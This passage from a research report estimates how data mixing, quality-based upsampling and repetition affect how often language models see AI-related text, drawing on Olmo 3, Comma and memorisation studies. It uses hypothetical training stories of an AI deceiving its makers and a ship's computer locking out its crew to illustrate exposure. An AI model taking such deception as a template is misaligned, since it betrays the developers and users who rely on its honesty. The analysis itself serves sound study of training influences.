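The long documents are all academic PDFs. Those in the final mix are about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens long, and the team left out the many longer ones in the pool. The team inserted tasks written by a language model into some of the documents. One type of task is to count how often certain words occur, and another is to turn a phrase and some extracts from the document into something like a debate, a dinner party or a film scene. A paper on AI safety could therefore lead to a short synthetic scene about AI, but a novel about robots is unlikely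 to appear in the last stage.

The stage also changes how much of a document the model can use at once. In pretraining, the software cuts text into windows of 8,192 tokens, so a 50,000-token report on AI policy is split into at least seven pieces. In the last stage, the windows are 65,536 tokens long and the software keeps documents whole where possible. Reading the report once in either stage adds 50,000 tokens to the model's exposure, but only in the last stage can the model connect the report's last page with its first.

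### Repeating the best pages more often

The Olmo team repeated good web pages and dropped bad ones, a method they call quality-aware upsampling. They ranked the pages in each of the 24 topics by quality score and divided them into 20 buckets, each with 5% of the topic. The best bucket in a topic could appear up to seven times on average, and the worst 40% of pages didn't appear.

To set the number of repeats in between, the team fitted a curve for each topic. If x is a page's quality rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the number of times the model sees it is

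f(x) = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)) when x is above 0.4, and 0 otherwise

The area under the curve is the topic's average number of epochs, which must equal the number of tokens the mixture requires from the topic divided by the number the topic contains. The curve also must not fall as quality rises, and its average over the top 5% must not exceed 7. A computer search finds values of C, p and λ that meet these conditions.

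As an example, suppose the mixture calls for exactly one epoch of a topic and the top bucket is at the limit. If λ is 0, then p is about 3.95 and C is about 62, which gives these averages:

| Quality rank within the topic | Average times seen |
|---|---|
| Top 5% | 7.0 |
| 90% to 95% | 4.9 |
| 85% to 90% | 3.3 |
| 80% to 85% | 2.1 |
| 75% to 80% | 1.3 |
| 70% to 75% | 0.7 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.3 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.02 |
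| Bottom 40% | 0 |

The best quarter of the pages supplies 93% of what the model sees from this topic. In Common Crawl topics with this curve, an explanation of neural networks that ranks in the top 5% of its topic appears seven times, while a story about a robot that ranks at 65% has roughly a 30% chance of appearing once. A mixture table would give both pages the same average.

Across all web text, the top 5% of pages in every topic could account for at most 7 × 5%, or 0.35 epochs, of the average 0.55. So up to about 63% of the web text Olmo 3 is trained on could come from 5% of the pool. The true share is lower if some topics didn't reach the limit of 7.

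Ranking within topics protects fiction to some extent. A short story labelled as literature is ranked against other literature pages, not textbooks. Under a single cut-off for the whole web, like the one used for DCLM-Baseline, a classifier that gives stories low scores could remove nearly all of them. In Olmo 3, the total amount of literature depends on the topic's weight, and the classifier only selects which literature pages to include.

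The topic labels contain errors, though. In a test set, Olmo 3's fast labeller recovered 72% of the pages that belonged under literature, and about 20% of the pages it labelled as literature belonged elsewhere. A misfiled story gets the wrong topic's curve and is compared with that topic's pages.

Like DCLM's classifier, Olmo 3's may favour text that sounds like a chatbot. The team trained it on the same kinds of examples of good text, plus two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. Olmo 3's web text also includes two years of pages from after ChatGPT's release. The team didn't measure whether chatbot conversations pasted into web pages score highly, but if they do, the model could see each of them up to seven times.

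Olmo 3 repeats documents by quality score, whereas the rehydration used in FineWeb2 repeats them partly according to how many copies the crawl contained. The Olmo team knew that a high copy count is a weak sign of quality, but their duplicate removal discards the count. A famous essay on AI risk with fifty copies in the crawl would therefore be repeated in Olmo 3 according to its classifier score, regardless of the number of copies.

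### Upsampling against a flat filter

The usual alternative is a flat filter, which keeps a fixed top fraction of pages and repeats all of them equally. The Olmo team compared the two by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. They scored the models in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers, so lower is better.

| Selection of web text | Questions | Mathematics | Code |
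|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50%, repeated 1.1 times | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30%, repeated 1.8 times | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10%, repeated 5.6 times | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5%, repeated 11.1 times | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Quality-aware upsampling | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Upsampling did better on all three sets, by a wide margin in mathematics and code. The comparison may overstate its advantage somewhat. The team made the filtered data repeat as much as it would in a run of 4.51 trillion tokens, but built the upsampled data directly for 100 billion tokens, so the two may not have repeated pages to the same degree.

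A separate test compared upsampling with changing the topic weights, with lower scores being better. Changing the topic weights alone gave 1.005 on questions, 0.778 on mathematics and 0.872 on code, while upsampling alone gave 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809. Using both gave the best result on each, at 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783. Developers who care about test scores therefore have a reason to change both the mix of topics and the selection of pages within each topic, and either change can affect how often a model sees text about AI.

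### Choosing weights with small models

DeepMind tried seven mixes before choosing one for Gopher. Developers can now search far more combinations by training many very small models, called proxies, and using them to predict how a full-sized model would perform. Chen and colleagues describe the version of this method used for Olmo 3.

They train each proxy, with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens with a different random mix. For 24 topics, they recommend at least 75 proxies, or three times one more than the number of topics. They test every proxy on 52 sets of questions and problems, and fit a formula for each set:

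predicted score on test i = c_i + exp(Σ A_ij w_j)

Here w_j is the weight of topic j, and c_i and A_ij are constants fitted to the proxies' results. Lower scores are better, so a negative A_ij means that more text from topic j helps with test i. A computer then searches for the weights with the lowest average predicted score. The search adds a small penalty for mixes that stray far from the topics' natural shares and caps how many times any topic can repeat.

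The proxies are a reasonable guide to somewhat larger models. When Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixes, the two rankings of the mixes had a correlation of about 0.90. With 1-million-parameter proxies, the correlation was about 0.73.

Chen and colleagues' method builds on two earlier ones, DoReMi (2023) and RegMix. They describe DoReMi as training one or two proxy models and adjusting the mixture weights during that training. RegMix, like their own method, trains many proxies on fixed mixes and fits a model to the results, but it used 512 proxies for 17 sources and did not limit repetition. Without a limit, a mix with 40% code would go through the code eight times if code were 5% of the dataset and training used as many tokens as the whole dataset contains.

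The limit on repeats also changes how much fiction a model sees. Chen and colleagues ran the search with limits ranging from two repeats to no limit. As they relaxed the limit, the weight of software development rose steadily and the weight of literature fell. This suggests that literature gets some of its weight only because more useful topics run out. Training for longer lowers the cap on each topic's weight, as allowing fewer repeats does. A developer who doubles the length of training on the same pool could therefore end up giving a larger share to literature, including stories about AI.

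For Olmo 3's web text, the search greatly raised the weights of science and software development. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix improved by 0.056 bits per byte on average, though it got worse on 13 of 54 tests. The tests cover mathematics, code and general questions, and none measures how well a model predicts fiction. If explanations of AI are mostly in the science and software topics and stories about AI are mostly in literature and entertainment, a search like this will usually shift AI text from stories towards explanations.

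The best mix depends on the tests used to choose it. The Olmo team made separate mixes for questions, mathematics and code, and each did best on its own tests. They also chose Olmo 3's weights in three rounds because some sources weren't ready at first. They weighted the web topics first, using DCLM-Baseline in place of their own unfinished web text, then the programming languages, then the PDF topics, and kept earlier choices fixed each time. Chen and colleagues found that reusing old weights like this kept 95% of the improvement from recomputing every weight after each change, with 74% fewer proxies. But it also makes Olmo 3's exposure to AI text depend partly on the order in which its sources became available.

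### Weights set by hand

Some developers still choose weights by judgement. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built a corpus from 30 sources, using only public-domain and openly licensed text. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, on about 1 and 2 trillion tokens respectively.

To judge the sources, they trained a separate small model on each large source for 28 billion tokens. They gave more weight to sources whose models did better, and aimed for at most six epochs of any source over 1 trillion tokens of training. They assumed the small sources were good and gave them the full six epochs. Weights chosen by MixMin, an automatic method, did no better.

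The assumption about small sources gives them a large advantage. If two AI articles are equally good, but one is in a small source and the other is in a large source that the model sees half of, the first gets twelve times the exposure. The corpus also limits which AI narratives the models can see. It includes openly licensed textbooks and old books whose copyright has expired, but few modern novels. But it also includes many wikis, and those about films or games could contain plot summaries of stories about AI.

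Training had two stages, and the final one used only high-quality sources, with different weights. The published settings imply about 965 billion tokens in the main stage and about 38 billion in the final stage for the 1T model, and about 1.93 trillion and 75 billion for the 2T model. A 1% share of the final stage is therefore about 0.38 billion tokens for the 1T model and 0.75 billion for the 2T model.

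The 2T model was trained on the same mixture for about twice as long, with up to 16 epochs on some sources. Doubling the intended limit of six epochs gives 12, so either some sources exceeded the limit in the shorter run or the final stage added more passes. Kandpal and colleagues say that a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would probably have worked better.

### Why a small test can choose the wrong mix

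Comma's second run illustrates a general problem with keeping weights fixed while training gets longer. Each source's share stays the same, but its number of epochs, w × T / U, grows with T. A small test therefore repeats a small source much less than the full run will, which makes the source look better than it will in the full run.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how large this error can be. They mixed FineWeb with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mix was 85% FineWeb and 15% WikiText, which goes through WikiText about 4.8 times. They then looked for the best mix in runs of about 232 million tokens, a sixteenth as long. In these short runs, the best mix had no FineWeb at all, an error of 85 percentage points. With only WikiText, a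 short run goes through the dataset just twice, but the full run would go through it 32 times.

The remedy is to shrink every source by the same factor as the training run. With a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of each source,

epochs = w × (T / 16) / (U / 16) = w × T / U

so each source repeats as often as in the full run. Short runs with this correction came within 10 percentage points of the best mix, and within 15 when the team used medical abstracts instead of WikiText.

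The correction isn't always better. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, extrapolating from tests at three or four different lengths beat it, though those tests used 44% and 94% as many tokens as the full run, respectively. The correction also did worse for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 repeats of WikiText in the full run, so the shrunken source gave it too little distinct text to learn from. All these results come from training runs that are short by current standards, and Zhou and colleagues judged each mix only by how well the model predicted the high-quality source.

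Olmo 3's proxies also had 30 million parameters. They trained on only 3 billion tokens, so they would have repeated most sources far less than the final run did. The cap on repeats limits the resulting error, but the proxies' results still don't account for repetition.

The same error could affect a decision about AI text. Suppose a developer has a 1-billion-token collection of AI stories and tests it in a 50-billion-token run, where it makes up 2% of the training tokens. The test run goes through the collection once. At the same weight, a 5-trillion-token run would go through it 100 times. The developer would learn almost nothing about the longer run from the test, even though AI stories have the same share in both.

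### Models with unpublished mixes

Developers of many other models publish the length of a stage but not enough about its contents to count AI text. *Olmo 3* lists the lengths of several models' long-document stages, including 800 billion tokens for Llama 3.1, 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1 and fewer than 20 billion for Nemotron Nano 2. If AI text made up 1% of each stage, that would be 8 billion tokens for Llama 3.1 and less than 0.2 billion for Nemotron Nano 2.

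The order of stages varies too. Llama 3.1 had its long-document stage before midtraining, Qwen 3 had it afterwards, and GLM 4.5 had it only after training on example conversations. Finding AI text in a long-document mix therefore doesn't show how late in training a model saw it.

Developers often don't publish their data mixes, even for models that anyone can download. According to the Olmo team, the leading open work on reinforcement learning for language models starts from models whose developers don't reveal their pretraining or midtraining data. For closed models, outsiders usually have neither the mixes nor the parameters.

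Even with an estimate of a closed model's total exposure to AI text, we would not know when in training that exposure occurred. Suppose AI text made up 0.5% of all training tokens, or 30.4 billion tokens, for a model with stages as long as those of the 7B Olmo 3. Those tokens could all come in pretraining, leaving none in the last 150 billion tokens of training, or they could all come at the end and make up 20% of those last 150 billion.

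## What a second or tenth pass adds

The counts so far weight every reading of a text equally. But a model that sees an essay on AI risk seven times doesn't learn seven times as much from it as a model that sees it once. Later readings add less and less to the model's ability to predict new text, and can eventually harm that ability, but they keep making the model more likely to reproduce the essay word for word.

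### The four-epoch rule

Researchers usually measure what a repeat adds by held-out loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it didn't see in training. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, always repeating the whole training set. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than another that went through 178 billion tokens once. This is the main evidence for a common rule that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text. GPT-3's 3.4 epochs of Wikipedia and the Pile's three are both within that limit.

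Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a formula for how repeats lose value. If a dataset has U unique tokens and the model goes through it R more times after the first pass, the training is worth as much as a single pass over

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. The constant 15 comes from their fit. The formula gives these values, counted in passes over fresh text:

| Passes over the same text | Worth in fresh passes | Worth of the last pass alone |
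|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |

The tenth pass over a text still adds more than half as much as the same amount of new text would, but the fortieth adds very little. No matter how many passes training includes, together they never add more than 16 times as much as the first.

The formula gives every pass some value, so it can't account for passes that do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues trained some models for 44 epochs, and these ended with a much higher loss than the formula predicts because their loss started to rise partway through training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same rise in models that repeated one type of text too many times. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that doubling the number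 of repeats more than doubles the damage.

The safe number of epochs also depends on the size of the dataset. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. With 1 billion tokens, repeated training was worth only three-quarters as much as the same amount of fresh text at about 5 epochs. The number of epochs needed to reach that point rose slowly as the dataset grew.

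### The value of a repeat against fresh text

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. For each model size, they first trained models once through fresh datasets of different lengths and recorded the loss. They then trained models several times through smaller datasets and looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss. They call the result the fresh-token equivalence, η:

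η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Here U is the number of unique tokens, D is the total number of training tokens including repeats (called T in earlier formulas), and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that gives the same loss in one pass. If η is 1, repeated tokens help as much as fresh ones, and if it is 0, they don't help at all. Suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens four times and ends with the same loss as a model that saw 34 billion fresh tokens once. The 30 billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 24 billion more fresh ones would have, so η is 24/30, or 0.8.

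The main experiment used Common Crawl text, models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, and up to 16 epochs. Training ranged from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter. At every length, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Later epochs were worth less, especially in short runs. With eight epochs, the average value of the repeated tokens was zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 at 300.

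Chai and Xiong then found the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. For a model with N parameters, this is roughly

2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

In their runs, the number of epochs hardly depended on model size. It was about four to five at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

For example, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens sees about 72 tokens per parameter. The formula gives 2.7 × 72^0.24, or about 7.5 epochs. The developer would have about 66 billion unique tokens and repeat them to fill the other 434 billion. At half value, those repeats are worth 217 billion fresh tokens, so the whole run is worth about 283 billion fresh tokens. Half is an average over all the repeats, so the second pass is worth much more than that and the last pass less.

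The 2023 formula would put the half-value point at about 25 epochs, regardless of training length. Part of the gap may come from weight decay, a common technique that keeps a model's parameters small. Chai and Xiong trained without it, and they cite Lovelace and colleagues' finding that weight decay reduces the harm from repetition.

Losing half the value of repeated tokens can still have a small effect on loss. Chai and Xiong also compared repeated runs with equally long runs on fresh text, and found that the extra loss from repetition is about

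0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (epochs − 1) × N / U

For the 6.9-billion-parameter example, z is about 0.68 and the extra loss is about 0.013 bits per byte. By that point in training, even a lot of fresh text would improve the model only slightly, so replacing it with repeats raises the loss only a little. Four epochs can therefore be "nearly as good as fresh" even when repeated tokens are worth clearly less than fresh ones.

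The ratio of 72 tokens per parameter is within the tested range, but the model is 19 times larger than the largest one in the main experiment and more than three times larger than any that Chai and Xiong trained. For many recent models, the ratio is also outside the tested range. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on about 850 tokens per parameter.

More importantly for counting AI text, nearly all of these results come from repeating a whole corpus, whereas a real mixture might include an encyclopedia five times and only half of the available web pages once.

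### When only part of the mix repeats

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In every run with repetition, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that the model saw once, and 10% came from a smaller pool that it saw many times. They varied only the size of the pool, which set the number of repeats.

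In its standard run, the largest model trained for 6.9 billion tokens, so 690 million came from the pool. These could be 69 million tokens read ten times or 690,000 read a thousand times. Held-out loss was worst between these two, at roughly 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. For the smallest model, it was worst at about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens.

At the worst point, loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. That can waste a lot of computing, because loss falls slowly as training gets longer. The largest model did only as well as a model trained without repeats on 67% of the computing, and the smallest did only as well as one trained on 81%. Chudnovsky and colleagues based these percentages on a curve fitted to six runs, and they are more confident that a peak exists than they are about its exact effect.

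The peak probably occurs because a model can memorise a very small pool without using much of its capacity, while a large pool with few repeats is close to ordinary data. A medium-sized pool takes up more capacity and still repeats often enough to distort what the model learns. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in a simple linear regression, so the effect may not be specific to language models.

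The worst number of repeats falls as models grow. If the trend continued to 6.9 billion parameters, the worst number would be about 8, close to the limit of seven that Olmo 3's developers set for their best web pages. But that model would be 20 times the size of the largest one in the study, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the trend for exact predictions about very large models.

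Chai and Xiong tested fewer repeats of larger parts of the mix. When half the training tokens came from a repeated subset of Common Crawl, two passes over the subset raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte. Eight passes raised it by 0.032 for a model with 45 million parameters and by 0.022 for one with 1.2 billion. These increases are well below those the formula for a whole corpus would give. No mix with repeats did measurably better than fresh text.

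Their results also suggest that repeating a very small source barely raises general loss. In their fit, the increase for a given number of passes is roughly proportional to the repeated share of the mix raised to the power 1.1. If eight passes raise loss by 0.022 at a share of 50%, they would raise it by only about 0.0003 at a share of 1%. The fit may not hold for such small shares. If it does, a developer who gives 1% of the mix to a collection of AI stories and goes through it eight times would see almost no change in general loss, which would be a poor guide to what the model had learned from the stories.

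The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary epochs with showing each chunk of the data several times in a row. The consecutive repeats raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a far larger effect than any of the partial repeats had.

The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong trained a separate small model on each of seven sources and found that loss fell for at least four epochs on every source. By 16 epochs, loss on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen. Novels about AI may therefore remain useful for more repetitions than code about AI, though the models had only 59 million parameters each.

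### Why recall can grow when loss doesn't

Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts texts it hasn't seen. The first time a model trains on a story about a ship's computer that locks out its crew, it can learn things that also help with other stories, such as how characters argue or what tends to follow a warning light. By the tenth time, it has learned most of this. It can still learn the exact sentences and the computer's name, but those help it predict only that story.

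A repeat can therefore fail to lower held-out loss and still strengthen the model's memory of a text. Chai and Xiong measured the gap between a model's loss on new text and its loss on text from its training data. In ordinary repeated training, the gap grew between the first and sixteenth epochs, and it grew most for sources with predictable wording, such as code.

People who worry about AI narratives care about specific content as well as general skill. A developer might stop at eight epochs because further passes no longer improve test scores, but we learn little from that about whether the model can recite a famous speech by a fictional AI, or whether the speech affects what the model says about itself.

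### How memorisation grows with the number of copies

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it exactly reproduced the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words on average. Each passage appeared between 2 and about 900 times in the Pile.

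The fraction of passages that a model could complete rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, so going from 100 to 200 copies added about as much as going from 10 to 20. Each extra copy added less than the one before, but the fraction was still rising at hundreds of copies. Under the older formula for held-out loss, further passes at that point have almost no value.

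A tenfold increase in model size also added 19 percentage points to the share of test passages completed. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. These percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text, because Carlini and colleagues chose many passages with a lot of copies.

Some passages are so predictable that a model could complete them without having seen them. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%. Most of the Pile-trained model's successful completions therefore came from memory.

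Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models write freely and counted how often the models reproduced sequences from their training data. A sequence with twice as many copies in the training data was reproduced more than twice as often. The models very rarely reproduced sequences that appeared there only once.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The first measures how often a model completes a passage correctly when prompted, and each extra copy adds less as that score approaches 100%. The second measures how often a model produces a passage unprompted, which has no such ceiling, so each extra copy can add more. For AI narratives, the first measure is closer to whether a model has learned a story, and the second to whether it brings the story up unasked.

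Each copy of a text also matters less when there are many. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares models that trained on a given document with models that didn't. Among texts that occur often, documents with more near-copies tended to change the models less when removed (correlation −0.39). Removing one news site's copy of an AI story from a corpus would therefore do little if forty other sites' copies stayed in.

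Newer work shows that the number of copies a model needs to memorise a text depends on the size of the model and of its training corpus. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares three model sizes. The median passage memorised by the smallest model occurred about 40 times per million training sequences, while the median for the largest model was about 9. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, some of them with inserted test passages. The experiment showed that a model memorises the same inserted text less well when it is part of a larger corpus, an effect the paper calls dilution.

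Timing may matter as well. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) ranks sequences from most common to rarest and counts how many times models had to see each one to memorise it. In 12-layer models, the count was roughly proportional to rank to the power of −0.7, so a sequence ten times further down the ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations. Models usually see rare sequences later in training, which suggests that they get better at memorising as training continues. If this holds for large models, a few passes over a story about AI in midtraining could leave a stronger memory than the same number early in pretraining.

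### Facts below the threshold

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model can see a fact thousands of times and still not learn it. They created biographies of fictional people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed these with educational web pages in different proportions, trained models on the mixtures, and tested their recall of the facts. Each time a biography appeared, they shuffled its sentences and chose the phrasings at random, so the models couldn't rely on fixed wording.

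In one experiment, models with 70 million parameters were trained for 32 billion tokens on a mixture that included 320,000 biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' weight rose from 10% to 25%, and began to climb steadily only above 30%. For models with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at a weight of 30% and about 80% at 40%.

At a weight of 20%, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero even after the team trained it for 512 billion tokens, enough for it to see each biography about 3,000 times.

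Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates wherever it reduces the loss most. If each biography makes up a tiny share of the mix, learning it reduces the loss less than slightly improving on web text does. More training doesn't change that comparison, because the shares stay the same. Once the biographies' weight is high enough, learning them reduces the loss more. All of them are equally common, so the model starts to learn many of them at around the same weight.

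Under this theory, whether a model learns something depends on its share of the training data as well as the number of times the model sees it. Suppose two models of the same size each see a story about AI 100 times, one while training on 50 billion tokens and the other on 5 trillion. The story's share is a hundred times higher for the first model, so only the first might retain its details.

Larger models have lower thresholds. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of about 1.15, so a model with ten times the parameters could learn facts about 14 times rarer. These experiments used much higher mixture weights than most small sources have in real corpora, but most of the models were much smaller too. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion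 parameters.

If a source is below its threshold, discarding part of it can help. The model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from all 1.28 million biographies. When the team kept only half of them at the same overall weight, each appeared twice as often, and the model answered 37% of questions about the full set correctly. Keeping 56% of the biographies raised accuracy to 40%, but keeping 62.5% dropped it to near zero.

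The team got similar gains with real Wikipedia biographies at a weight of 10%. Keeping half of them made a model learn four times as many facts. Adding short versions with just a name, birth date and occupation made it learn up to 20 times as many, because the same number of tokens then stated each fact more often.

Facts in a real source appear at very different frequencies, so each has its own threshold, and the total amount a model learns from the source may show no sudden jump. An encyclopedia's AI articles might mention Alan Turing hundreds of times and a minor chess program once. A small model could learn a lot about Turing from them and nothing about the chess program.

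### One story many times or many stories once

A developer can fill the same number of training tokens with a few stories about AI repeated many times or with many stories used once each. In an invented example, every story is 5,000 tokens long and shows an AI deceiving its makers.

| | 10 stories, each seen 1,000 times | 10,000 stories, each seen once |
|---|---|---|
| AI story tokens seen | 50 million | 50 million |
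| Unique AI story tokens | 50,000 | 50 million |
| Times the model sees the theme | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Times the model sees one story's details | 1,000 | 1 |

Effective exposure is the same in both cases, but the models would probably learn different things. The first could probably recite long passages and name the characters, and it might treat the deception as a feature of those ten plots. The second would probably remember few names or sentences, but it would have seen AI systems deceive people in 10,000 different settings. The easiest way for it to predict such stories better is to learn what they have in common.

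This is an inference from experiments on loss and facts. A theme is also harder to define than a birth date, because it has no single correct answer and stories can contradict each other. If half of the 10,000 stories showed an honest AI, the model might learn which kinds of story end in deception without forming a general expectation about AI.

Several results suggest that variety makes exposure more useful for predicting new text. Chai and Xiong compared two mixes with the same number of unique tokens and the same total number of repeats. In one, the model saw a larger set of text twice, and in the other, a smaller set four times. Loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher with the smaller set. The difference is small, but the two mixes were also fairly similar, much more so than the two sets of AI stories above.

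Chai and Xiong also tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass, so that a word might be one token the first time and three the next. This artificial variety made the model slightly worse in runs of up to four epochs, but it reduced the loss by 0.022 bits per byte at eight epochs and by 0.154 at 16.

Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden words, so each pass over a text gives them different words to predict, whereas ordinary models always predict the next token. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that for diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs. When they fitted the 2023 formula, its constant was about 500 instead of 15.

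Repetition can help a model recall specific facts more than variety does. Gu and colleagues' models learned more when trained on half as many biographies, each repeated twice as often. Repetition can also help after pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a model on long worked solutions, more passes over a small set can work better than one pass over a larger set, for the same amount of computing. Which of the two sets of AI stories has more influence may therefore depend on whether we test the model on the stories themselves or on new situations.

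A model can also see the same fact in many different documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counts how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the paper reports evidence that the documents caused the improvement. A model that saw the script of *The Terminator* only once could therefore still know the plot well from the reviews and plot summaries that survive deduplication.

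Researchers who count AI narratives can record these kinds of exposure separately. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes how to do this for passages from the Pile, with separate counts of exact copies, texts with nearly the same wording, and texts with similar meaning. For a story about a deceptive AI, the first two counts would help predict whether a model can recite it. The third would be a better starting point for estimating how often the model was trained on the same idea in different words.

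## A worked estimate of how often AI narratives are seen

Brown and colleagues published the size, weight and epochs of each source in GPT-3's training data, which is enough to carry out the whole calculation if we assume how much of each source is about AI. Below, "published" means that a model's developers reported a figure, "measured" means that someone counted it in a corpus, and "assumed" means that we guessed it for this example.

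### AI text in GPT-3's training

Suppose AI text makes up 0.5% of filtered Common Crawl, 2% of WebText2, 1% of each book collection and 0.5% of Wikipedia. WebText2 gets the highest share because technology news is probably more common on pages linked from Reddit than on the web as a whole. GPT-3's published weights add up to 101%, so the table uses each weight divided by 1.01. The last two columns show how many AI tokens the model would see in 300 billion tokens of training, first with sources weighted in proportion to their size and then with GPT-3's weights.

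| Source | Unique tokens (published) | Weight (published, rescaled) | AI share (assumed) | AI tokens, proportional weights | AI tokens, GPT-3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 410 billion | 59.4% | 0.5% | 1.23 billion | 0.89 billion |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 21.8% | 2% | 0.23 billion | 1.31 billion |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 7.9% | 1% | 0.07 billion | 0.24 billion |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 7.9% | 1% | 0.33 billion | 0.24 billion |
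| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.01 billion | 0.04 billion |
| Total | 499 billion | 100% | | 1.87 billion | 2.72 billion |
| Share of training | | | | 0.62% | 0.91% |

WebText2 supplies 21.8% of the 300 billion training tokens, or about 65 billion. At an AI share of 2%, that includes 1.31 billion tokens of AI text. The total across all sources is about 2.7 billion AI tokens, or 0.91% of training tokens. AI text makes up 0.62% of the unique tokens, so the mixture weights multiply its share by about 1.45.

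Most of this rise comes from WebText2, which gains 1.08 billion AI tokens. That is more than the net increase of 0.85 billion because Common Crawl loses 0.34 billion. The two book datasets change the total little, since Books1 gains 0.17 billion and Books2 loses 0.09 billion. Wikipedia gains only 0.04 billion because it makes up just 3% of training, even though its weight is five times its natural share.

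The 2.7 billion tokens include repeats. On these figures, the model sees WebText2's 0.38 billion AI tokens about 3.4 times each and most of Books1's AI tokens twice. It sees about 1.6 billion different AI tokens in total, or 1.7 billion if WebText2 held the 22.9 billion tokens that OpenAI had counted earlier.

### Which assumption matters most

To see how much depends on each guess, we can halve or double one AI share at a time and leave the rest alone.

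| AI share changed | Training share if halved | Training share if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (0.5%) | 0.76% | 1.20% |
| WebText2 (2%) | 0.69% | 1.34% |
| Both book collections (1%) | 0.83% | 1.06% |
| Wikipedia (0.5%) | 0.90% | 0.92% |

WebText2's share matters most because it supplies 48% of the AI tokens. A wrong guess about Wikipedia makes almost no difference. The training share is 0.45% if all the guesses are twice the true values, and 1.8% if they are all half the true values.

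If we measure errors in percentage points instead, an error in Common Crawl's AI share matters most. Raising that share by one point, from 0.5% to 1.5%, would raise the AI share of all the training text to 1.5%. The same increase in WebText2's share would raise it only to about 1.1%. A researcher therefore needs a more precise figure for Common Crawl, where AI text is also rarer and harder to count.

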